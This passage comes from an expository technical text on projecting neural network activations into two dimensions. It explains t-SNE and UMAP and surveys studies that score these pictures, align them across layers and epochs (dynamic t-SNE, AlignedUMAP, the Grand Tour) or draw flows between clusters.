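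$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ is different for every point. The user sets it indirectly by choosing the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that each point should have:

$$\mathrm{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

For example, suppose a point has only three others around it, at distances 1, 1 and 3. With $\sigma_i = 1$ the probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the perplexity is 2.1 because the third point has almost no probability. With $\sigma_i = 3$ they are 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24, and the perplexity rises to 2.9. The user chooses a perplexity, typically between 5 and 50, and the algorithm searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives each point that perplexity, so the curves are narrower in dense regions than in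 sparse ones.

The next step averages the two conditional probabilities and divides by the number of points, $n$, to give $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$. This gives even an outlier enough weight to determine its place in the picture.

In the plane, t-SNE replaces the Gaussian with a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom, which falls off much more slowly. If $y_i$ is the position of point $i$ in the picture, then

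$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l}(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

The change addresses what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Eleven points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 1,024 in ten dimensions, while doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4. A plane therefore doesn't have enough room for all the points that are moderately far from a given point. If the method used a Gaussian in the plane as well, many weak attractions would pull these points towards the centre and close the gaps between clusters.

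The Student-t distribution falls off more slowly than the Gaussian used in the older version of the method, so less similar points can move outwards while close neighbours stay roughly where they were. Two points in the same place have the maximum similarity. A pair that should have half the maximum would be 0.83 apart in the picture under the Gaussian and 1 apart under the Student-t. A pair that should have a hundredth of the maximum would be 2.1 apart under the Gaussian and 9.9 apart under the Student-t.

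The positions $y_i$ minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

This penalises some errors more than others. If two points are close neighbours ($p_{ij} = 0.1$) but the picture places them far apart ($q_{ij} = 0.01$), the pair adds 0.23 to the total. If the values are swapped, the pair adds −0.023, and the mistake raises the total only by using up probability that other pairs need. A good score therefore depends mostly on keeping neighbours together.

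To find the minimum, the algorithm starts from random positions near the centre and repeatedly moves each point a little way against the gradient

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij})(y_i - y_j)(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}$$

Each pair of points behaves as if connected by a spring, which pulls them together if they are too far apart for their similarity and pushes them apart if they are too close. Van der Maaten and Hinton used 1,000 steps and multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by 4 for the first 50. This makes the points form tight clusters early on, leaving enough empty space for whole clusters to move around.

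The procedure can settle into different arrangements from different starting positions, and some are worse than others. In one plot in *Visualizing MNIST*, the zeros form two clusters because a cluster of sixes got stuck between them. Someone who didn't know the data might conclude that there are two kinds of zero.

Van der Maaten and Hinton warn that t-SNE may work poorly on data with many independent directions of variation, because it relies on straight-line distances between neighbours. They suggest, for example, running it on the output of a neural network that has already found a simpler description of the data. People who project hidden layers do much the same thing, but usually to learn about the network.

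### UMAP

UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) presented in *UMAP*, also places neighbours close together, but it starts from a graph. It connects each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours and gives the connection from $x_i$ to $x_j$ the weight

$$v_{j|i} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d(x_i, x_j) - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbour, so that neighbour always gets weight 1. The algorithm chooses $\sigma_i$ to make the weights of the $k$ connections add up to $\log_2 k$, so $k$ plays much the same role as the perplexity. It then combines the weights in the two directions as $v_{ij} = v_{j|i} + v_{i|j} - v_{j|i}v_{i|j}$. If the weights are 0.9 one way and 0.2 the other, the result is 0.92, whereas an average would be 0.55.

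The similarity of two points in the plane is $w_{ij} = (1 + a\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^{2b})^{-1}$. With $a = b = 1$ this is the curve that t-SNE uses, and the default values are about 1.93 and 0.79. The positions minimise

$$\sum_{i \neq j} v_{ij}\log\frac{v_{ij}}{w_{ij}} + (1 - v_{ij})\log\frac{1 - v_{ij}}{1 - w_{ij}}$$

The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other pairs apart. Unlike $q_{ij}$, the similarities $w_{ij}$ aren't divided by a sum over all pairs, so the algorithm can apply the second term to a few randomly chosen pairs at a time, which makes it fast. The original t-SNE becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 points, though later approximations can handle many more.

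The shortcut also changes the picture. In *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning*, Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022) show that it has the same effect as keeping the sum over all pairs but fixing its value at the number of pairs divided by $m$, where $m$ is the number of random pairs drawn for each pair of neighbours. For the 70,000 MNIST images and $m = 5$, this value is about 490 million. In t-SNE the sum is typically 50 to 100 times the number of points, or 3.5 to 7 million here. Neighbours have to move much closer together for the sum to reach the larger value.

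UMAP's clusters are therefore tighter than those of t-SNE. Damrich and colleagues varied the fixed value on MNIST and got a continuous series of pictures. At low values the digits overlapped, at intermediate values the picture resembled the t-SNE plot and then the UMAP plot, and at very high values the clusters began to merge. The data were the same throughout, so a wide gap between two clusters in a UMAP plot may owe a lot to the method. (A later section covers distortions of this kind.)

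### What Olah saw in hidden layers

*Visualizing Representations* uses several projection methods to look inside networks. For the MNIST network with 100 sigmoid units, Olah draws two graphs linking each image to its nearest neighbours, one based on the raw pixels and one on the trained hidden layer. The digits are tangled in the first graph and much better separated in the second. The essay attributes the improvement to training, but it doesn't show the same layer before training or give a score for either graph.

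A more surprising result comes from a network that translates English into French, which Sutskever and colleagues published in 2014. The first half of the network reads an English sentence word by word and produces one list of numbers, which the second half turns into a French sentence. Olah recorded this list for many sentences, immediately after the network finished reading each one, and projected the lists with t-SNE. The clusters mostly corresponded to the first word of the sentence, although one might expect sentences with similar meanings to be close together, since the list has to contain everything the translation needs. Some clusters contained smaller ones for the second word, and sentences beginning with "This" and "That" were partly mixed.

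Olah offers two explanations. When the activations are recorded, the network is about to produce the first French word, so they may emphasise whatever it needs for that word. The first word may also be the hardest to translate, because the network can use the words it has already produced to help with later ones. The essay doesn't test either explanation, but the first could be tested by recording the activations again a few words into the translation and checking whether the clusters now follow a different word. The plot is still good evidence that the first word strongly affects which sentences are neighbours. It doesn't show that the rest of the sentence is missing from the activations, and the network could hardly translate the sentence if it were.

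Other plots in the essay show what a network has learned about its data. In a network trained on language tasks, words for cities, food and body parts each occupy their own area. A map of Wikipedia articles, based on a network that predicts which words occur in a text, has large regions for sports, music, films, species and science, with smaller ones inside them for topics such as tennis. Olah compares such a network to a telescope because we can use it to learn about the data as well as the network itself. This makes the plots harder to interpret, because a cluster can come from the data, what the network has learned, or both.

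The shapes in a projection can also come from the activation function. Olah trained a network with a layer of five sigmoid units on MNIST and projected that layer with PCA, which keeps straight lines straight. The picture looked like the shadow of a cube. Sigmoid units usually output values close to 0 or 1, so most points sit near one of the 32 corners of a five-dimensional cube or along its edges. A layer of ReLU units produced spouts extending from a single point, because these units often output exactly zero, which places many examples at the origin or on an axis. These shapes show very little about handwritten digits and are easiest to see in layers with few units.

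Olah concludes from this experience that a plot of high-dimensional data must let the reader both inspect individual points and get an overview of the whole. The usual advice to label the axes doesn't help, because the axes of a t-SNE plot have no meaning. Without labels or a way to look up points, Olah's own plot of thousands of words would only show that the data probably aren't random. Looking up words one by one isn't enough either, since finding the words for body parts could mean checking hundreds of points. Van der Maaten and Hinton met both requirements for MNIST by drawing each digit's image at its position. This works for small, simple images, but sentences take up too much space, so Olah recommends interactive plots with categories that the reader can highlight.

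### Scoring a picture

In 2016, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues added measurements to such pictures in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained two kinds of network on each of three collections of small images: MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers, also with ten digit classes) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object). One was a multilayer perceptron with four hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, and the other was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. For most plots they recorded the activations for 2,000 random test images and projected them with t-SNE at its default settings.

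Their score is the neighbourhood hit. For each point in the picture, they found its six nearest neighbours and calculated the share in the same class. For example, a 3 whose nearest neighbours are five other 3s and one 5 gets 5/6, or 83%. The neighbourhood hit is the average over all the points. If ten equally common classes were scattered at random, it would be about 10%.

| Images | What the picture shows | Neighbourhood hit |
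|---|---|---|
| MNIST | raw pixels | 89.12% |
| MNIST | perceptron, last hidden layer, untrained | 83.78% |
| MNIST | perceptron, last hidden layer, trained | 98.36% |
| SVHN | perceptron, last hidden layer, untrained | 20.94% |
| SVHN | perceptron, first hidden layer, trained | 52.78% |
| SVHN | perceptron, last hidden layer, trained | 67% |
| SVHN | convolutional network, last hidden layer, trained | 85.02% |
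| CIFAR-10 | convolutional network, last hidden layer, trained | 53.43% |

On SVHN, the last hidden layer of the trained perceptron separates the digits better than the first. Rauber and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their networks. The convolutional network scores higher than the perceptron and is also more accurate, classifying 93.76% of the SVHN test images correctly, compared with 77.38% for the perceptron.

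Both networks also scored higher on images they had been trained on than on new ones. The perceptron reached 71.43% on a sample of the training images and the convolutional network 93.83%. A large gap between a network's scores on training images and new images can be a sign that it has learned its training examples without learning a rule that carries over to new ones.

Rauber and colleagues treat clear separation in a projection as a sign that the classes are easy to tell apart, but they don't treat overlap as a sign of difficulty. The output layer works with all 512 units of the last hidden layer, so it can separate classes that overlap in the plane. The CIFAR-10 picture, for example, has a neighbourhood hit of only 53.43%, yet the network classifies 78.7% of the same images correctly.

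### What an untrained network already separates

The projection of the untrained MNIST network showed clear clusters, with a neighbourhood hit of 83.78%. Rauber and colleagues had expected the digits to be mixed up, because the network's weights were random.

This is probably because similar images stay similar in a random network. Each unit adds up the pixels with random weights, so two images that differ in only a few pixels give nearly the same total at every unit, and the same is true in the next layer. In MNIST, images that look alike usually show the same digit. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that labelling each image by its nearest neighbour in the raw pixels gave the wrong digit only 5.75% of the time. A random network that roughly preserves these neighbourhoods will produce a picture with well-separated digits.

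A plot of a trained layer doesn't show how much of the class separation came from training. In the picture with a score of 98.36%, most of the separation was there before training. The score is 14.6 points higher than the untrained layer's and 9.2 points higher than that of the raw pixels. In SVHN, colours and backgrounds vary, so pixels are much less informative about the class. The untrained layer scores 20.94%, not far above chance, and training adds 46 points. The SVHN picture is therefore much stronger evidence that the network learned something, even though its final score is lower.

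A plot of a trained layer should therefore come with plots of the raw data and of the same layer with random weights, made from the same examples with the same settings. Olah's MNIST comparison includes the raw data but not a layer with random weights. His conclusion is probably right anyway, because in the later study by Rauber and colleagues, random layers separated the digits slightly worse than the raw pixels did, by five points. That gap is hard to interpret, since they report a single score for each condition, and other random weights or another run of t-SNE would give somewhat different scores.

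### Light digits and dark digits

In the SVHN projections, Rauber and colleagues noticed that each digit seemed to form two clusters instead of one, most clearly in the convolutional network. When they looked up the images, they found dark digits on light backgrounds in one cluster and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other. They knew of no earlier description of this pattern, although hundreds of publications had used the dataset.

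Whether a digit is light or dark has nothing to do with which digit it is. Rauber and colleagues therefore predicted that removing this difference from the images would make the networks more accurate. They blurred each image slightly, converted it to greyscale, and applied a Sobel filter, which measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel. The filtered image is bright along the digit's edges, whether the digit was light or dark. They then trained the same two designs on the new images.

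The perceptron's accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points (1,030 more test images classified correctly), and the convolutional network's rose by 0.65 points (169 images). The neighbourhood hit rose by 9.06 points for the perceptron and 1.43 points for the convolutional network, and the double clusters disappeared from the pictures. Rauber and colleagues say the convolutional network gained less because it had less room to improve and because its filters can already do something similar to the Sobel filter.

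The picture led to a prediction that could have failed, so this is much stronger evidence than the picture alone. It still doesn't prove that the difference between light and dark digits held the networks back, because the preprocessing also removed colour and fine detail, and either change might have helped. A comparison with images that were only blurred and converted to greyscale would have separated these effects. Other researchers already knew that a different treatment, evening out local contrast, sometimes improves accuracy on this dataset, but they hadn't connected it with light and dark digits.

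The lesson about untrained networks also applies here. A light 3 on a dark background and a dark 3 on a light one differ at almost every pixel, so the two groups are probably far apart in the raw images. If so, the networks failed to discard a difference that was there from the start, rather than learning to distinguish light digits from dark ones. Colouring a plot of the raw pixels by light and dark would be an easy check.

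These experiments are about a decade old, and the networks are tiny by current standards. But a review by de Bodt and colleagues, which grew out of a 2024 research seminar, gives two-dimensional pictures much the same role, as a tool for exploratory data analysis. Researchers look for patterns without a fixed hypothesis, and anything the pictures suggest then needs a separate test. Critics have compared reading such plots to reading tea leaves. De Bodt and colleagues concede that a visual impression can be misleading and hard to shake off, but argue that its immediacy also helps researchers notice things they weren't looking for, including wrong labels and duplicated examples.

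Rauber and colleagues found a wrong label this way in a plot of 2,000 SVHN training images. Only two points were marked as errors of the convolutional network, and one of them was the mislabelled image. In the MNIST plot, points surrounded by a different class were often digits that people would also find hard to read, such as a 3 that the network took for a 5. But they advise caution with single points, because another run of t-SNE might not place the same ones in odd positions.

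### Plotting units instead of examples

In all the pictures so far, each point is a row of a layer's table. Rauber and colleagues also plotted the columns, so that each point is a unit and units that respond similarly to the dataset are close together. They defined the distance between units $i$ and $j$ as $1 - |r_{ij}|$, where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between their activations across the images. The distance is 0 if the two units always rise and fall together or always move in opposite directions. For this plot they used multidimensional scaling, which reproduces all the distances as closely as possible, because it gave more coherent groups than t-SNE.

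Each unit in the last hidden layer of the convolutional network for MNIST was coloured by how useful it was for telling 8s from other digits. Before training, the useful units were scattered across the plot, but afterwards they were all close together. The same happened for the other digits. Here the untrained network showed almost no pattern, so training must have produced the grouping.

The two kinds of plot can be combined. In the SVHN network, unit 460 was one of the most useful for recognising 3s. Rauber and colleagues coloured the plot of the images by this unit's activation and found that it was high in only one of the two clusters of 3s, the one with light backgrounds. The unit was also strongly activated by a 5 on a light background that looked rather like a 3.

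## Following the same points from one layer to the next

Comparing t-SNE pictures of a network's first and last hidden layers can show that the classes are better separated in the last one, but not how they became separated. A reader who finds the 3s at the top left of one picture and at the bottom right of the other can't tell whether the network moved them. The objective that t-SNE minimises depends only on the distances between points in the picture, so rotating or mirroring the whole picture doesn't change it, and swapping two distant clusters changes it very little. The positions of the clusters therefore vary randomly from run to run.

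Procrustes analysis undoes part of this. It finds the rotation and shift of one picture that bring its points as close as possible to their counterparts in another. But it moves the picture as a whole, so if a second run has arranged the clusters differently, it can't restore their order.

The layers are also hard to compare. In the MNIST perceptron of Rauber and colleagues, an image has 784 coordinates at the input and 1,000 in the first hidden layer, so the distance between a point in one space and a point in the other is undefined. Layers of equal width aren't much easier to compare, because unit 5 of one layer has no particular relation to unit 5 of the next.

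Alignment means adjusting the pictures of successive layers so that movement between them reflects the network and not the drawing method.

### Starting every layer from the same picture

Rauber and colleagues made a t-SNE picture of the first hidden layer from a random start, then started every layer's picture from the resulting positions. The points then moved only as far as each layer's neighbourhoods pulled them.

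A more obvious approach is to chain the pictures, starting each layer's picture from the finished picture of the layer before. Rauber, Falcão and Telea (2016) tried this in *Visualizing Time-Dependent Data Using Dynamic t-SNE* and rejected it, because each layer gets a better start than the one before, so the pictures improve even if the data don't. To demonstrate this, they chained 100 t-SNE runs of 1,000 steps each on identical copies of one dataset, a network's hidden activations for 2,000 MNIST images. By the fiftieth copy the picture had clearly changed, and it was still changing slowly at the hundredth. Someone who took the copies for layers would have attributed these changes to the network, although they came only from the unfinished optimisation.

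Each layer's projection starts from the same positions and runs for the same number of steps. Each image then has one position per layer, and joining these positions gives a trail. Rauber and colleagues decided against animation because it is hard to follow thousands of moving points over many frames. Thousands of crossing lines are also hard to read, so they used a bundling algorithm that pulls nearby trails together. A trail's colour shows the digit, and its brightness increases with layer depth.

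In the trained MNIST perceptron, most trails through the four hidden layers were short. The digits were already well separated in the first layer, and later layers made some clusters more compact and moved some further from the rest. Only a few trails ran from one cluster to another. Rauber and colleagues inferred that the layers after the first mainly refine the clusters.

Part of this stability comes from the method, because t-SNE exerts little force between distant points. A cluster that starts in one corner therefore tends to stay there, even if another corner would suit the layer slightly better. Repeating this with the last layer's picture as the common start would show how much the choice of starting picture matters. MNIST is also an easy case, since the digits are already well separated in the raw pixels. Trails for the SVHN perceptron, whose last hidden layer separated the digits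 much better than its first, would have been a better test of whether later layers only refine what earlier layers have done.

To follow one layer through training, they put all the epochs (complete passes through the training data) into a single t-SNE run. Six snapshots of 2,000 images make 12,000 points in one picture, so all their positions are comparable. t-SNE placed the early epochs in the centre without any information about time. A combined run is possible because a layer keeps the same units throughout training, which isn't true of successive layers. Even then, the original t-SNE is slow with this many points, and points from different epochs share the same space, so showing one epoch alone leaves misleading gaps where the others were.

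### Penalising movement

A starting position has no further influence once the points begin to move. Dynamic t-SNE instead optimises all the pictures together and charges each point for moving between them:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t + \frac{\lambda}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big\lVert y_i^{(t)} - y_i^{(t+1)}\big\rVert^2$$

$C_t$ is the ordinary t-SNE cost of picture $t$, $y_i^{(t)}$ is the position of example $i$ in it, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly movement is penalised. Because the distances are squared, one jump of 3 units adds 9 to the inner sum, while three moves of 1 unit add 3. The formula therefore favours gradual movement. It doesn't compare coordinates between datasets, so it can also handle layers of different widths, although Rauber and colleagues tested it on training epochs.

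Rauber and colleagues first built a dataset whose true movement they knew. It had ten clusters of 200 points in 100 dimensions, and at each step every point moved 10% of the remaining distance towards the centre of its cluster. With $\lambda = 0$, the clusters changed places from picture to picture, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ they stayed in place and shrank, as they should. On SVHN activations over 100 epochs, the same setting replaced sudden rearrangements with smooth changes. They still found it hard to tell how much of the remaining movement was real.

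They point out that the penalty has a side effect. If two pictures of an early step are about equally good, the method picks the one that looks more like the next step, so a clear separation late in the sequence can create a clearer separation early on. This is a serious problem when the steps are layers, because the analyst often wants to know at which layer the classes separate, and layer 1 might show distinct clusters partly because layer 4 has them. Comparing each aligned picture with an unaligned one of the same layer is a sensible precaution.

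UMAP has an equivalent called AlignedUMAP. The umap-learn documentation page *How to use AlignedUMAP* describes Procrustes analysis and initialisation from shared points as simpler options, but recommends optimising the pictures together for better alignment. The user supplies the datasets in order and a list that matches points in each dataset to points in the next. For the layers of a network, the list simply matches each example to itself. One parameter sets how many neighbouring datasets the alignment includes, and another sets how strongly it pulls matching points towards the same position. A stronger pull keeps the points in place but lowers the quality of each picture.

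Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *2-MAP*, propose a rule for choosing the strength. For two representations A and B of the same examples, they minimise

$$C = C_A + C_B + \alpha\sum_i \lVert y_{A,i} - y_{B,i}\rVert$$

where $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the ordinary UMAP costs. To find out how much the cost varies by chance, they run UMAP ten times without alignment from random starts. They then try $\alpha = 0.1$ and divide it by ten until the aligned pictures cost no more than the average unaligned run plus one standard deviation. (For these comparisons they leave out the part of the cost that rewards pushing unconnected clusters ever further apart.)

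The rule can also leave plots almost unaligned. Liu and colleagues tried it on two datasets with nothing in common, one made of four separate clusters and the other a random walk. The largest acceptable $\alpha$ was so small that the results looked like ordinary UMAP plots. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.01 by hand made the plots match but misrepresented the data.

Their example with real layers uses ResNet-50, which they trained to recognise 196 kinds of car. They compared a late layer that averages activations over the whole image with the fully connected layer that follows it. For the training images, the pictures of the two layers aligned well, and some groups of cars that overlapped in the first were clearly separate in the second. For the validation images, the arrangements in the two layers were so different that the rule left them unaligned. The lack of alignment suggests that the last layer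 rearranges unfamiliar images much more than familiar ones. A picture with an acceptable total cost can still have a small distorted region, because such a region hardly changes the total.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Time-Dependent Multidimensional Projection Techniques* (Vernier, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) compares nine methods for projecting changing data, using ten datasets and twelve quality measures. None was best at everything. Methods that represented each moment well tended to move points unnecessarily, and t-SNE and UMAP were notably unstable. PCA and autoencoders (neural networks that compress data and reconstruct it) offered the best compromise when a single projection was used for the whole sequence.

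Vernier, Comba and Telea (2021), in *Guided Stable Dynamic Projections*, show that one PCA for all ten steps faithfully reproduces the inward movement of the shrinking clusters from the dynamic t-SNE test, while a new PCA at each step makes the points spiral. They also combine t-SNE with the common PCA by pulling each t-SNE point towards its PCA position, which gave a good balance in their tests. But a common PCA needs the same columns at every step, which a network's layers don't have.

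### Holding a linear projection still

Li, Zhao and Scheidegger extend the linear approach in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*. They argue that the size of a change in the picture should match the size of the change in the data, a principle they call data-visual correspondence.

In a linear projection, an example whose activations are the row vector $x$ appears at $xP$, where $P$ is a matrix with one row per unit and two columns. When the activations change by $\delta$, the point moves by $\delta P$, regardless of how the other examples change. In t-SNE and UMAP, each point's position depends on the whole dataset, so a change in one class can move every point.

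Any single linear projection hides most of a wide layer. The Grand Tour, which Asimov described in 1985, slowly rotates the data in the high-dimensional space and projects it onto the screen, so every possible view eventually appears. PCA would be a poor substitute in the output layer of a classifier, because each class adds about the same variance and the first two components each capture little more of it than the third.

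Users can also choose a view themselves. Row $i$ of $P$ is the place on the screen where the axis of unit $i$ ends, and the interface lets users drag these endpoints around. This is easy to interpret in the softmax layer, which turns a classifier's final scores $z_i$ into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

An image that the network assigns to class $i$ with full confidence sits at endpoint $i$. If the network splits its confidence equally between two classes, the image sits halfway between their endpoints.

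Li, Zhao and Scheidegger used this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They dragged the endpoints for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots to the corners of a triangle. Most of the images that were difficult for the network lay near the edges of the triangle, so its output was usually split between two kinds of shoe, and only rarely between sandals and ankle boots. Images of pullovers, coats and shirts also filled the inside of their triangle, so the network's output was split among all three. In the t-SNE plot the shoes formed separate clusters. UMAP brought them together, but its plot didn't distinguish confusion among three classes from confusion between pairs of classes.

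Keeping the projection fixed while a network trains shows when the network learns each class. One MNIST classifier recognised eight of the digits early on, but started to recognise the 1s only at epoch 14 and the 7s at epoch 21. In a suitable linear view, each of these two classes moves to its corner at that epoch. In t-SNE, dynamic t-SNE and UMAP pictures of the same epochs, the change is hard to find even if you know when it happens. UMAP and t-SNE also kept producing quite different pictures from one epoch to the next after epoch 30, when the network had begun to settle.

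Li, Zhao and Scheidegger also plot the error for each class, which shows the two digits learned late just as clearly, but the Grand Tour shows them without anyone having to think of splitting the errors by class first. The order in which this network learned the digits may be particular to its training run, so it would be risky to conclude that 1s and 7s are generally hard to learn.

They also compared CIFAR-10 training and test images. Most training images moved to the corner of their class and stayed there, while test images kept moving back and forth. This is a sign of overfitting, like the gap between training and test scores in the SVHN networks.

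### Taking the rotation out of a layer

Between two layers the data and the axes both change, so holding the projection still is no longer enough. Take a layer with two inputs and two units that multiplies everything by −1:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

This is the half-turn from Olah's animations of narrow layers. If the points move in straight lines, a point that starts at $x_0$ is at $(1-2t)\,x_0$ at time $t$, so the whole dataset collapses to the origin at $t = 0.5$. Olah avoids this collapse by rotating the plane gradually. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger leave out the half-turn because the Grand Tour rotates the data anyway, and some view of the new layer looks exactly like the old layer.

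The general method relies on the singular value decomposition, a theorem that splits any matrix into three simpler ones:

$$A = U\,\Sigma\,V^{T}$$

$U$ and $V$ are rotations (possibly with a reflection), and $\Sigma$ is zero except for the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ on its diagonal, none of which is negative. If the rows of $X$ are the examples, a linear layer without its bias turns $X$ into

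$$XA = XU\,\Sigma\,V^{T}$$

Rotating a cloud of points doesn't change any distances or angles in it, so $XU$ describes the first layer as well as $X$ does. We can likewise rotate the output by $V$, which gives $XAV = XU\Sigma$ because $V^TV$ is the identity. The layer now takes $XU$ to $XU\Sigma$, which multiplies the first coordinate by $\sigma_1$, the second by $\sigma_2$ and so on.

For the layer that multiplies by −1, we can choose $U = I$, $\Sigma = I$ and $V = -I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Both singular values are 1, so nothing moves. A more interesting case is

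$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

which sends $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$ and $(0, 1)$ to $(-0.5, 0)$. This is a quarter turn combined with stretching in one direction and squeezing in the other. Its singular values are 2 and 0.5, so in the aligned animation $(1, 0)$ slides out to $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ slides in to $(0, 0.5)$. At time $t$, coordinate $i$ has been multiplied by $(1-t) + t\sigma_i$. This is never negative, so no point crosses to the other side.

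The same algebra works for layers of different widths. If a layer maps 512 activations to 10, $\Sigma$ has at most 10 non-zero singular values. The layer discards the other coordinates of $XU$, at least 502 of them, and they shrink to zero in the animation. A bias only shifts the whole cloud. Convolutional layers are linear, so the method applies to them too.

ReLU isn't linear, but it acts on each unit separately, and the axes before and after it are the same. Replacing the projection $P$ with $VP$ returns to those axes without changing the picture, since $(XU\Sigma)P = (XA)(VP)$. ReLU can then move the points within that view. This keeps the view continuous from layer to layer, so a viewer can trace a pattern found at the output back towards the input.

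Li, Zhao and Scheidegger justify this by claiming that the rotations in a network's linear steps matter much less than scaling and nonlinear steps. They are right about how the examples are arranged within a layer, because rotation doesn't change their positions relative to each other. The claim is less convincing about how the network works, because the effect of ReLU depends on where the points lie relative to the axes, which rotation changes.

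The layer that multiplies by −1 shows the problem if a ReLU follows it. The points $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$ become $(-1, -2)$ and $(-3, -1)$, and ReLU sends both to $(0, 0)$. Without the multiplication, ReLU would have left them unchanged. In the aligned animation, the points stay still during the linear step and then suddenly merge, so the viewer doesn't see the rotation that caused the merger. Discarding rotation is therefore reasonable for seeing where classes separate or merge, but explaining why they do requires including it.

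### Shoes, and eights that became zeros

With the layers aligned, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger traced a pattern in the Fashion-MNIST network backwards. In the softmax layer, sandals, sneakers and ankle boots form a group apart from all other clothing, and this separation was already visible in layer 5. They took the view from the output, so they didn't have to search layer 5 for one that showed the separation. This matters because in a layer with more units than examples, some linear view can separate almost any two groups, and the demonstration used only 500 examples. But shoes look different from shirts in the raw pixels, so an untrained network might show some of this separation too.

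They used the same tools on adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Starting with 89 images of the digit 8, they repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that made the network more likely to answer 0. By the end, it classified all 89 as zeros with high confidence. In the softmax layer, most of the points moved from the corner for 8 to the corner for 0, but some detoured near the centre, and the images these points represent tended to be noisier.

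One layer earlier, before the softmax, the altered 8s stopped near the boundary between the two classes and formed a flat sheet separate from the real zeros. The softmax output depends on the differences between the scores. If the score for 0 is 5 higher than the score for 8, the share for 0 is already $e^5 \approx 148$ times as large, and a larger lead hardly changes the output. The altered 8s therefore end up in the same corner as the real zeros, even though the real zeros have a much larger lead. The separate sheet suggests that a detector could distinguish these 8s from real zeros by their scores, though an attacker who knew about the detector might be able to get around it.

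### Branches and wide layers

In the Grand Tour networks, each layer depends only on the one before it. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger say that each branch of a branching network can be viewed separately, but that showing several branches together needs more research. Wide layers are also difficult to handle. To align a convolutional layer, they wrote it out as a single very large matrix, which is feasible for small images. For larger images, they point to a faster way of computing the decomposition.

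Residual networks are a special case of branching, and in one respect they are easier to draw. A residual block turns $x$ into $x + F(x)$, where $F$ is the part with the weights. The identity path carries the old coordinates through, so the input and output share the same axes, but only if the block keeps the width the same. One projection $P$ then works for both, with no rotation to remove, and each point moves by exactly $F(x)P$. Decomposing the weights inside $F$ would not align the block correctly, because it would ignore the identity path.

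Li, Zhao and Scheidegger think t-SNE and UMAP make better use of two dimensions than linear views when the aim is to find clusters. They also suggest using a nonlinear method to reduce a layer to a moderate number of dimensions and then touring the result.

### Groups that split and merge

Another solution is to give up positions. *Deep Dive into Deep Neural Networks with Flows* (Halnaut, Giot and colleagues, 2020) sorts the examples into groups at each layer and draws the groups as boxes in a column. Bands connect the columns, and the width of a band shows how many examples go from one box to the next. If a box contains both 4s and 9s, and the two digits go to different boxes in the next column, the next layer has separated them. The boxes don't need coordinates, so it doesn't matter how many neurons each layer has.

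Halnaut and colleagues form the groups from estimates of how much each unit contributed to the network's output, not directly from the activations. They calculate these estimates with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and gives each example a pattern of contributions at every layer. They compare these patterns by the angle between them, link each example to its most similar ones, and look for densely connected groups in the resulting graph. They assume that an example resembles at most as many others as an average class contains, so with 10,000 test images and ten classes, they link each image to at most 1,000 others.

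In a small convolutional network with 98.5% accuracy on MNIST, the 1s and 7s formed their own groups in the early layers. The 0s and 6s separated at the second convolutional layer, and the 4s and 9s at the first fully connected layer, where a few 5s remained mixed with 3s. This order is by layer in a trained network, so it doesn't conflict with the Grand Tour network learning 1s and 7s late in training. A network may take a long time to learn a class that it then recognises in its first layers.

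The diagram can also suggest that a network has more layers than it needs. Halnaut and colleagues took VGG16, a network that had learned to classify photographs, and retrained only its last layer on MNIST, which gave about 97% accuracy. The first convolutional layers already separated most digits except 3 from 5, 4 from 9 and 0 from 6. The grouping then alternately improved and worsened until the first fully connected layer, where it improved suddenly. Halnaut and colleagues suggest that some of the layers between contribute little to this task. Removing those layers and measuring the accuracy would test this.

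Working backwards from the output also makes the word "early" ambiguous. The contributions at layer 1 depend on the weights of all the later layers and on the network's answer, so two 7s can have similar patterns there partly because the network eventually calls both of them 7. The diagram therefore shows when the network's use of its activations becomes similar for a class, which may be earlier than the point at which the activations themselves separate. Halnaut and colleagues note that their framework accepts other kinds of analysis, so grouping the raw activations would provide a direct comparison. The trajectories of Paluzo-Hidalgo's linked shapes have a similar dependence on the output. (HOLE, which a later section covers, also draws flows between clusters.)

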